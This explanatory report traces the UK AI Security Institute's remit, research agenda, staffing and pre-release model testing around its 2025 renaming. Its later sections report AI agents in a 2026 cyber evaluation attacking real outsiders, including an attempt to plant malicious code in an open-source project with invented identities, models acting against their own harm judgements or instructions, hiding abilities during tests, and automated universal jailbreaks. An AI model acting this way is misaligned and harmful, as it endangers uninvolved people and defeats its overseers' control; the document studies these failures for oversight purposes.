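# The UK AI Security Institute's Research Before and After Its 2025 Renaming

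## What the government said would change, and what it said would not

The AI Security Institute is a British government research body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it on 14 February 2025; both names are abbreviated AISI. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when the Prime Minister broke up the department and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

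When Peter Kyle, the minister in charge of DSIT, announced the new name in February 2025, he said the institute's work would not change. In the same press release, DSIT gave the institute a new team for research on crime and ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech. These two messages are hard to reconcile, and judging which describes AISI better requires comparing what its researchers did before and after the announcement.

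A few terms recur in the dispute. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are a developer's measures to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Misuse is harm that people cause by using AI, for example in cyberattacks, weapons development or fraud. Loss of control is harm from AI systems that act without effective human oversight and that nobody can easily correct. Alignment is research on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend.

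### From taskforce to institute

AISI began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the Technology Secretary announced in April 2023 to build British capability in the kind of model behind ChatGPT (*Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, a UK government press release). Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair in June and recalled in the taskforce's first progress report (2023) that DSIT had one frontier AI researcher on its staff when he arrived. The taskforce was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023, and "AI Security Institute" is the body's fourth name.

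On 1 and 2 November 2023 Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed that frontier models could do serious and even catastrophic harm through deliberate misuse or failures of control and alignment. The UK government's public guide to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), put misuse and loss of control at the centre of the talks and left misinformation, bias and discrimination to other international bodies and to each country's domestic policy.

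The government gave AISI a wider remit than the summit. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), set the mission: to keep Britain and the rest of the world from being caught unawares when AI improves quickly or in ways that nobody foresaw. The institute was to evaluate advanced AI systems, carry out basic safety research, and pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. Early evaluations would probably cover four areas:

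- Dual-use capabilities: how far a model could help malicious people with cybercrime, biology and chemistry, persuasion, disinformation campaigns or the acquisition of weapons.
- Societal impacts: psychological effects, privacy harms, manipulation, biased outputs and reasoning, effects on democracy and on trust in institutions, and systemic discrimination.
- System safety and security: how well safeguards stand up to attack, and what might strengthen them.
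- Loss of control: whether a model can deceive its operators, replicate on its own, or adapt to human attempts to intervene.

AISI would not be a regulator, certify any system as safe, or take responsibility for decisions to release one. The government promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 funding each year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show a continuing need for it.

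### The announcement, statement by statement

Kyle announced the renaming at the Munich Security Conference, days after an international AI summit in Paris. In the accompanying UK government press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he promised that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change", then immediately spoke of a "renewed focus" on people who would use AI against the UK and its allies.

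Some of what DSIT presented as new had precedents. It announced a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the research arm of the Ministry of Defence, but the 2023 paper had already said that AISI would draw on defence and national security experts. The criminal misuse team was more clearly new. It would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to research crimes such as fraud and the making of child sexual abuse images. The 2023 list of evaluation areas included cybercrime but did not mention fraud or child sexual abuse images.

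In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle told AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, "open or closed", an instruction missing from the press release. He said the government would share the results with allies but could not discuss them in public. Open models had been in scope since 2023. The secrecy is a bigger change, because the founding paper referred to making the institute's work "available to the world", although it also allowed AISI to withhold results it could not share safely.

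The government's wording on bias varied between texts. According to the press release, AISI "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", which sounds like a decision to stop something. In Munich, Kyle said in the present tense that the institute's scientists "are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons committee on science and technology, and again used "will not focus". The letter also placed work on bias elsewhere in DSIT, in the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports remedies for bias in AI systems, and in work on AI assurance, meaning checks that organisations adopt AI safely. *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), a written statement to Parliament on the same day, said that the team's work "doesn't centre on" such matters and that the new name reflected priorities "they have always focussed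 on". This statement commits the government to less than the press release does, because work that doesn't centre on bias can still include some research on it.

Freedom of speech was not among the four evaluation areas of 2023, so the government was ruling out a subject it had never assigned. Bias and discrimination were only part of the societal category, and Kyle did not say what would happen to research on manipulation, privacy or psychological harm.

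Loss of control caused the most confusion. DSIT left it out of the press release, and Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, inferred that the institute no longer seemed to be concerned with AI "running amok". Kyle's Munich speech contradicts this. He said that AISI's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic". Both texts for Parliament repeat the warning that risks may come "from the models themselves". The institute has remained concerned with the subject. In November 2026 it warned of "significant limitations" in current safety methods, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

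The new name is a poor guide to what would change, because the government had changed what it meant by security. In the 2023 paper it defined AI security as protecting AI systems against attack, theft and leaks, and AI safety as preventing all harms from AI, deliberate or accidental. In 2025 it used "security" to mean the security of the country and its citizens. By the 2023 definitions, nearly everything on Kyle's list, from chemical weapons to fraud, is safety work.

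### Had the focus been on security "from the start"?

Hogarth, still the chair, said in the press release that the institute's focus "from the start has been on security". Good evidence supports this as a description of emphasis. The taskforce's first advisory board included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, a deputy national security adviser, and the government's chief scientific adviser for national security. Hogarth's progress report opened by discussing models that might worsen threats to cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Bletchley agenda also stressed misuse and loss of control.

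That statement is not true of the whole remit. The 2023 paper lists biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things to evaluate, and it gives societal impacts the same standing as the other three areas. At the launch, the UK government promised in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* to explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely.

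The taskforce had begun to staff this work even before the summit, bringing in two co-founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to develop "social evaluations" of frontier models. In early 2024 the AI Safety Institute reported that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, was joining as research director to lead its work on societal impacts. According to Meyer, AISI also invited grant applications on such topics, including the risk that AI in transport or emergency services might reinforce social biases. This evidence doesn't show how AISI divided its staff or money among the four areas, and societal research may well have been the smallest. But it had a mandate and a senior scientist in charge, and Kyle left out both when he said "always".

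### Criticism and defence

Critics who objected to the loss of social harms could therefore point to a real change in the institute's stated remit. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias. Birtwistle cited scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and argued that neglecting such harms could turn the public against AI. That last argument addressed the government's own aims, since DSIT had presented the renamed institute as a way to raise public confidence in AI and speed its adoption.

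The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, made a different complaint in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). It noted that "safety" covers things that may be inherently faulty, such as aircraft, while "security" implies an attacker. An institute that studied only misuse would therefore miss faults in the models themselves. Kyle's remarks on human control partly address this complaint, but they do not clearly cover the group's other example, a model that malfunctions while helping to run a water system or an electricity grid.

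The AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected to the turn towards defence. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf, had led the taskforce's cybersecurity partnership in 2023. Khlaaf (2025) saw the tie to the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was preparing to use frontier AI in its military and security services. Attackers can exploit weaknesses in such models and may be able to extract sensitive training data. Khlaaf feared that superficial checks "under the banner of security" would clear these systems before they were ready, and proposed evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships".

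Kyle had described the defence partnership more modestly, as a way to assess what frontier models can do in science with both civil and military uses, so the first half of Khlaaf's argument concerns what might follow rather than what DSIT announced. The press release itself supported the second half. Alongside the renaming, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its models in public services, and Anthropic's chief executive promised to keep working with AISI on evaluating AI. A government that hopes to buy from a company has some reason to go easy on it. But AISI had relied on developers' cooperation since 2023, well before it was renamed.

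In Munich, Kyle made the best case for the change. He argued that deciding what counts as bias is a political judgement, and that AISI's staff are scientists: "They are not politicians – nor should they be." Other parts of government can deal with fairness, while AISI concentrates on the most serious emerging risks, where it has rare expertise and access to secret information. The previous government had divided the work in much the same way for the Bletchley summit, which makes the division harder to dismiss as an invention of 2025. Brad Carson, president of the US group Americans for Responsible Innovation, did not mind the new name so long as the research continued. "The title above the door may change," he said in a statement published in MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*.

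Kyle's case is weakest where it moves from deciding what is unjust to measuring bias. A scientist can test whether a model treats two groups of people differently without ruling on whether the difference is unjust, and the 2023 paper proposed technical tools for detecting bias in training data. The alternatives Kyle pointed to for bias work also look inadequate. As he described them, neither the Fairness Innovation Challenge nor the assurance work involved testing frontier models for bias, and by November 2025 another DSIT minister, Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, was describing the challenge to Parliament in the past tense.

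Meyer offered a political explanation, that Britain was aligning itself with President Trump. The timing fits, since that same week Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration, and Vice President JD Vance had told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. In a statement that Axios (2025) received in advance, Kyle called AI a technology to "supercharge, not suppress". However, the government gave other reasons for not signing, and Kyle did not mention the Trump administration in Munich or in either text for Parliament. The American connection is plausible as a motive for the new name and the sentence on bias, but it explains little about the institute's research afterwards.

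### What would count as a change

If Kyle was right, AISI's research on loss of control, safeguards and alignment should have continued after February 2025, with crime research added. Societal research should have shrunk or stopped if the critics were right, and research on misuse should have displaced other work. Staffing also matters, because a team that loses its specialists in a subject has dropped that subject, even if its published agenda still lists it.

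AISI can test a model before release only if the developer voluntarily gives it access, so a change in its testing may be due more to the companies than to the minister. Its research also depends on how much money it has and for which projects. The 2023 funding promise came from a Conservative government that lost office in July 2024, seven months before Kyle spoke in Munich, so even a sharp change in the budget could not by itself be attributed to the renaming.

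## The research agenda and the staff

AISI published a list of its research areas in February 2024, a year before the renaming, and another in May 2025, three months after it. The second list keeps most of the first. The clearest changes are that it adds crime and drops bias, although AISI had begun to move away from bias well before Kyle ruled it out.

### The two lists

The AI Safety Institute (2024) planned to test models in four areas. One was misuse, which covered cyberattacks and dangerous knowledge of chemistry and biology. Another was societal impacts, which covered how AI affects the people who use it and what tasks they use it for at home and at work. The other two were safeguards and autonomous systems, meaning models that act online with little supervision. The institute called this an initial agenda and expected to add other risks as it hired people to study them.

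The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, covers six risk areas. AISI also set up research on the science of evaluation, which checks whether its own and other organisations' measurements can be trusted, and research on solutions, including safeguards.

| February 2024 | May 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: cyberattacks | Cyber misuse | Continued |
| Misuse: chemistry and biology | Dual-use science | Renamed |
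| Autonomous systems | Autonomous systems | Continued |
| Safeguards | Safeguard analysis | Continued, as research on solutions |
| Societal impacts: effects on users | Human influence | Renamed, with more on manipulation |
| Societal impacts: how people use AI | Societal resilience | Expanded |
| Societal impacts: bias | None | Dropped |
| None | Criminal misuse | New |
| None | Science of evaluations | New as a separate area |

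The match between "dual-use science" and chemistry and biology is the hardest to check, because AISI withheld the details of that work. AISI defined dual-use science as the risks of AI that is very good at scientific tasks, which could include more than chemistry and biology. But in the agenda's introduction, it still counted chemical and biological risks among the most serious.

Societal resilience was only partly new in 2025, although AISI described it as a new activity. The 2024 plan already included studying what people use AI for, and a week after the renaming the website of the former AI Safety Institute mentioned "societal resilience research". The new agenda is much broader, though. AISI wanted to track people's overreliance on AI, markets that become unstable when many AI agents interact, threats to jobs, and the risks of building AI into critical national infrastructure. Tracking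 the infrastructure risks partly addresses the Center for AI Policy's worry about models that malfunction in water systems or electricity grids.

AISI gave three criteria for choosing subjects: whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, whether the most advanced AI makes it much worse, and whether a government research body is well placed to find solutions. It also said it had changed its programme over time in response to the technology and to "government and international priorities". Ministers therefore had some influence on the agenda, but AISI did not say which changes were due to ministers.

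Beaumont (2025), AISI's director at the end of 2025, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit, reflected in our new name". This is hard to reconcile with Kyle's promise that the work would stay the same. However, Beaumont had joined months after the renaming and did not say what the institute had given up. Most of the achievements in the review, such as tests of cyber and biological capabilities, are in areas that AISI had already chosen in 2024.

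AISI called the agenda a snapshot of its priorities, but left the text in place after publishing its Frontier AI Trends Report at the end of 2025. Two texts from 2026 suggest no new direction. In the middle of that year, AISI still gave cyber misuse, autonomy, human influence, societal resilience, safeguards, alignment and control as examples of its research. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that in October it issued technical guidance on gaps in the training and evaluation of frontier models.

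### Bias was fading before the renaming

The 2024 plan included two experiments on bias. In one, AISI repeated an earlier study of image generators with a newer and wider range of models. The newer models made better pictures but still showed stereotypes. When researchers asked for "a poor white person", some models still produced pictures of people who were mostly not white.

The other experiment was AISI's own. Its researchers invented profiles of teenagers with various interests and personalities, then asked a language model to recommend a career for each. They changed the teenager's sex or the parents' occupations to see whether the advice changed too. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4% of the time. With less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%. AISI chose career advice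 because a biased answer could affect what someone earns.

AISI prepared the bias experiments for the Bletchley summit, but its interest was already shifting by the time it published the results. It said it would build on them by studying more realistic conversations, especially their effects on people's psychology and beliefs. In May 2024 AISI published test results for five language models already in public use. The tests covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous action and attempts to bypass safeguards, but not bias.

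So bias was already a low priority under the Conservative government that founded the institute, but it remained a permitted subject until the renaming excluded it.

Career advice is one example of how AISI's questions changed. In its 2025 agenda, AISI planned to study whether people who take AI's advice on careers, health or relationships end up better or worse off. That would be useful to know, but it would not necessarily reveal the problem AISI found in 2024, because a model could help its users on average and still steer poorer teenagers away from the careers it recommends to richer ones.

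### Social research continued

Most of the other social research continued. The human influence team studies whether AI can persuade or deceive people, draw them into one-sided emotional bonds, or steer them without their noticing. It mainly runs laboratory experiments with volunteers, but it also surveys public opinion. In one survey of more than a thousand people, most British respondents agreed that AI should not express emotions and should disclose that it isn't human.

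The team's best-known work is a study, with more than 76,000 participants, of what makes conversational AI persuasive. According to Beaumont, it was the first paper that AISI published in the journal *Science*. The institute still featured it on its homepage in October 2026. AISI had said in early 2024 that it would study AI's effects on what people believe, so the paper is good evidence that this line of research continued after the renaming. But a study of this size may have begun before February 2025, and AISI could have finished it without starting new projects on the subject.

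The AI Security Institute (AISI) was still starting social research more than a year after its change of name. An agreement with Google DeepMind in late 2025 covered AI's effect on the economy and "socio-affective alignment", which concerns how AI systems affect people emotionally and socially. In April 2026 AISI published a human influence paper on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. Its researchers found that the way users phrase their messages affects how sycophantic a model is. The following month AISI announced a collaboration that included research on societal resilience.

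Some of this research also serves a security purpose. In one experiment, human and AI players question each other by chat and try to work out who is lying. AISI wanted to know how well a model can manipulate people and read their intentions, abilities it called "a critical link in the risk chain for loss of control". It also expected the team's expertise to help colleagues who study social engineering, in which an attacker tricks people into giving up information or access. That may explain why research on manipulation continued and research on bias did not. A model that gives worse advice to poorer teenagers does social harm, but it doesn't help an attacker or weaken human control.

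Publications are a poor measure of how much effort each subject receives. AISI stated in the agenda that it "cannot publish the full scope of our methods and research objectives" because the work is sensitive. In 2024 it was already keeping its methods confidential and planning to release only a selection of its results. A paper on flattering chatbots is easier to publish than one on chemical weapons, so social research probably makes up a larger share of AISI's papers than of its work.

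### The new work on crime

The criminal misuse team is the clearest result of the renaming. It works with the Home Office, national security bodies and law enforcement to find out where AI gives criminals substantially more help than they could get from the internet or the dark web.

In the agenda, AISI described the team's first evaluations. With other parts of government, it wrote a set of requests for technical help with crime, including one about embezzling from an employer without being caught. Some requests were openly harmful, while others could have had an innocent purpose. AISI reworded and repeated them to make a larger set, put them to a variety of models, and had another model grade each answer as a refusal, substantial help or something in between. If a model often gave substantial help, that would suggest its developers had not trained it well enough to refuse.

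AISI acknowledged that this test used only text, allowed only one exchange at a time, and measured whether a model would answer rather than whether the answer would make a crime easier. To fill that last gap, AISI planned to compare the help people get from AI with what they can find through an internet search. It also planned to extend its tests to images, sound and video, which fraudsters can use to impersonate someone. The agenda describes how the team began its work but doesn't report any scores or name the models.

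DSIT's press release named two crimes, one of which was child sexual abuse material. Three months later, AISI described this as an "emerging area" in which it was still exploring how to help.

Crime is also missing from some of AISI's later summaries of its work. Beaumont's account of testing in 2025 mentions cyber, chemical and biological, and alignment tests, but not criminal misuse, and AISI's mid-2026 examples of its research omit it too. These omissions are only weak evidence that the team is small, because the 2026 examples also leave out chemistry and biology, which AISI clearly works on.

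### Loss of control and the letter to the Prime Minister

The autonomous systems team kept its name and purpose. In 2024 AISI wanted to know whether models could copy themselves, deceive people or build more capable models. By 2025 it was asking more directly whether a model could evade human controls and would be inclined to try. Beaumont reported new work on early signs of self-replication and on models that hide their abilities during testing. Meyer's fear in February 2025 that the institute was losing interest in such dangers has proved wrong.

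The strongest evidence is a letter of 29 November 2026 from the institute's directors, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. They warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They added that AI development could pass increasingly to AI systems "at the same time as the ability to monitor those systems weakens" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). They knew of no method for making a model consistently act as its developers intend. According to The Straits Times, there was also no reliable evidence that current safety techniques, already limited, would be adequate for much more capable systems.

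The directors concluded from this that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they said they were "highly uncertain" about this. They were also unsure whether AI development would ever reach recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own, better successors without human involvement.

Press accounts of the letter include several measurements. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving faster still. According to Faisal, Anthropic said that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and OpenAI valued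 its research agents' use in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. These figures show that the companies are handing over a great deal of work to AI, but not how much faster their research goes as a result.

AISI explained the reasoning at more length in the *Technical primer* it published with the letter. Its staff wrote that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up. They also connected loss of control with misuse, because if AI speeds up research, models that can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons will arrive sooner, perhaps before anyone has measured the risks or tested protections against them. An institute worried about attackers therefore also has reason to study whether AI can improve itself.

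On 30 November, Burnham read two passages of the letter aloud to the House of Commons Liaison Committee, whose members question the Prime Minister. He went a little further than the directors had, saying that recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributed that remark to the letter, but the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) shows that it was Burnham's own. He also credited Rishi Sunak with founding the institute and called it "a global asset".

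The government's response went well beyond research. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Burnham proposed four principles for an international agreement:

- People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers must be open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks.
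- AI must serve the public good and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to adopt these principles as a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered AISI's expertise to other countries. AISI is to publish details of new international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December 2026. For now, the government is relying on persuasion. Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by AISI, but he announced no law requiring either.

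### Money, staff and leadership

The same announcement referred to £500 million from the 2026 Budget, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The £500 million pays for testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so it is not AISI's budget. The Prime Minister's Office did not say how much would go to testing.

In mid-2026, the AI Security Institute reported funding of £66 million a year. It also had priority access to publicly funded computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. The £66 million figure alone is not enough to establish whether the institute's funding rose after the renaming.

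AISI's staff has clearly grown a great deal. The institute had about two dozen researchers in February 2024 and more than 30 by that May, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). By mid-2026 it had more than 100 technical staff. These counts may not be exactly comparable, since "technical staff" can include engineers who do no research. With the additional staff, AISI could add a team on crime without taking researchers away from other subjects, though the totals do not show how many people work on each subject.

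Most of the institute's senior scientists stayed after the renaming. In mid-2026, Summerfield, whom AISI had hired to lead research on societal impacts, was still a research director. Geoffrey Irving, who had led teams at major AI companies, was chief scientist, and Hogarth was still chair. Summerfield's continued presence in a senior post suggests that the government did not mean to end social research in February 2025.

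Jade Leung, who had become chief technology officer by May 2024, gave up that job at the end of September 2026 and stepped back as the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office attributed this to personal circumstances in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She stayed at the institute as vice-chair, became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Leung had helped build AISI's research programme from its early days, so her move is a loss of full-time expertise. It came 19 months after the renaming, and the announcement does not link the two.

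The director changed more often. Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer of GCHQ, joined in the second half of 2025 and served as interim director. Choosing someone from an intelligence agency fits the new name, although the institute's ties to GCHQ go back to 2023. By November 2026 the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed the warning to Burnham about loss of control.

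## Testing models before release

AISI chooses its research subjects, but developers decide which unreleased models it can test. In the 19 months after the renaming, AISI continued to get early access to models, and it published tests of how they behave as well as what they can do. In September 2026, the White House asked two developers to delay AISI's access.

### How a test works

A pre-deployment test begins when a developer gives AISI access to a model before its public release. The model may be an unfinished version. For example, AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, from November 2025, covers a "pre-release snapshot" of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

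Testers often need more access to a model than customers get. Developers add classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests and actions, to their models. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, explains that the institute can switch these filters off because it is a trusted partner. If it left them on, it would learn how well the filters work but not what the model could do for an attacker who got past them. AISI can sometimes also read a model's chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before it acts.

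AISI then runs several kinds of test. To measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, it puts an AI agent in a cyber range, a simulated network, and asks it to find a protected piece of data. The agent works alone over many steps, and AISI repeats the exercise many times because results vary. Other tests attack a model's safeguards. In February 2026, AISI described an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests.

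Alignment tests check whether a model will misbehave when it has the chance. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (April 2026) simulated work inside an AI company to observe how models behaved when helping with safety research.

After testing, AISI reports to the developer, which decides whether to fix anything and when to release the model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI's pre-deployment tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. But AISI can't block a release. It also has no legal power to demand a model, and only new legislation could give it that power.

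### Voluntary access before and after the renaming

In June 2023, Sunak said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. At the Bletchley summit in November, a larger group of developers agreed with governments that states should have a role in testing models before release. These were political promises, and the test results AISI published in May 2024 were for models already on the market.

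At the end of 2024, AISI and its American counterpart, then called the US AI Safety Institute, jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. They had access to each model for a limited time before its release, and tested its abilities in biology, cyberattacks and software development. Testing before release was therefore an established but recent practice when Kyle renamed the institute two months later.

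The government later signed memoranda with Anthropic, at the time of the renaming, and with OpenAI, in July 2025. AISI agreed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind that December. Such memoranda record what each side intends to do and normally create no legal duties. In October 2026 AISI was still promising recruits "priority access to top models" on its homepage, wording similar to Sunak's three years earlier.

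By the end of 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 AI systems in two years, according to its Frontier AI Trends Report. The total includes tests under both names, so it doesn't show whether testing sped up after the renaming. AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, but they were becoming harder to find. The time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart.

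AISI doesn't need permission to test open-weight models, because developers publish them for anyone to download and run. In Munich, Kyle had told AISI to test models "open or closed". In 2026, AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at cyberattacks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If American developers stopped giving AISI access to their closed models, it could still study similar abilities in open ones, but only months later and too late to warn anyone before the closed models were released.

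### The Mythos 5 evaluation

In late July 2026 an AISI cyber evaluation went wrong while comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models and 122 runs. Anthropic had already launched Claude Mythos 5, the model at the centre of the incident, but AISI had the kind of special access needed for pre-deployment tests. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and, as was then its normal practice, given the agents access to the open internet.

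In ten of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to press a software developer into approving it. A person spotted the code and refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but said that several cases had come close to causing it.

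AISI was partly at fault. In a number of runs it had worded the task wrongly, so the agent saw no permitted way to succeed. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it was not watching the runs live. Staff discovered the problem when general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. But bad instructions do not fully explain the behaviour, because in some runs the agent went outside the task even though it had what it needed to solve it properly.

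Six AISI researchers then studied why the model had acted as it did in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). During long AI tasks, software periodically condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, and the model continues from there. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation with no internet connection. They also asked it separately whether the attack was acceptable.

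After about four additions on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would cause harm and was out of bounds. Yet it kept attacking in every sample, even after 16 additions. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. The researchers put this instruction in the summary, whereas operators would normally put it in the original prompt, so the result does not show how often the model would disobey an instruction given in the usual way.

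Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that the evidence supported "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 often said, for bad reasons, that its targets were simulated, and then used this to justify continuing. It did so more than any other model they tested, but others also acted against their stated judgement. Six of seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The exception was Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 5.5.

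### Why newer models behaved better

Anthropic's main explanation is better training. It published the evidence in September 2026 in a report on four other incidents, in which its models broke into real systems during tests built by a different partner. In a simulation of one of these tests, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause of the biased reasoning, but found that more alignment training reduced it in a separate test, and suggested that updated training might explain the improvement.

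AISI was more cautious about Opus 5.5. After reading the model's reasoning, Järviniemi and colleagues thought it might have behaved better partly because it was aware that someone could be testing its alignment. When a model shows this awareness, it generally doesn't attack. If a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested, it might behave worse when it doesn't suspect this.

The two explanations are compatible and partly concern different models. Anthropic's explanation has some experimental support, but a reduction in biased reasoning on one test does not prove that training caused the fall in harmful actions. Anthropic was wary of applying its results to the real world because the newer models took harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were simulated.

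AISI's explanation is also incomplete. Anthropic's audits estimate how often awareness of a test affects a model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures of 35% of transcripts for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for the later Mythos 5.2. A difference of one percentage point could hardly explain why Mythos 5.1 often attacked in AISI's experiment and Opus 5.5 never did. But the audits aren't limited to cyber tests, and Opus 5.5 may be especially good at recognising those. To settle the matter, researchers would have to make a model less aware of being tested and see whether the attacks returned. cheema criticises Anthropic for reporting how common this awareness is but saying little about its effect on behaviour.

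Newer models do not always behave better. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that this OpenAI model, tested before its public release, attacked outsiders more often than two of its predecessors.

These findings are an argument for outside testing. Anthropic admitted that its own checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

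The incident also made access harder to grant. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations. It also set requirements for outside partners before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. AISI stopped giving agents internet access by default and began building monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test.

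### The access dispute

In June 2026 the US government imposed temporary export controls that restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners without first giving it to AISI. Kelly describes this as the first time that AISI had no part in testing an Anthropic model before release.

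Anthropic said at the launch that only certain US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

Politico reported a reason for the change on 24 September. The White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites a senior US official who said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received them. The official said the policy applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report the next day.

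On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

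AISI's later publications confirm that it regained access. Järviniemi and colleagues had tested Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 by 23 October. They used full chains of thought and switched off the cyber classifiers, which requires the developer's cooperation even when a model is already on sale. On 1 December, AISI's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team (2026) reported results in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* for a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weakness. The team had again switched off the cyber safeguards, but did not say whether it had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before the model's release.

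| Model | Launch in 2026 | Did AISI have it before launch? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | By late September | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No, but it had access by 23 October |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Reportedly not, but it had access by 23 October |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not |
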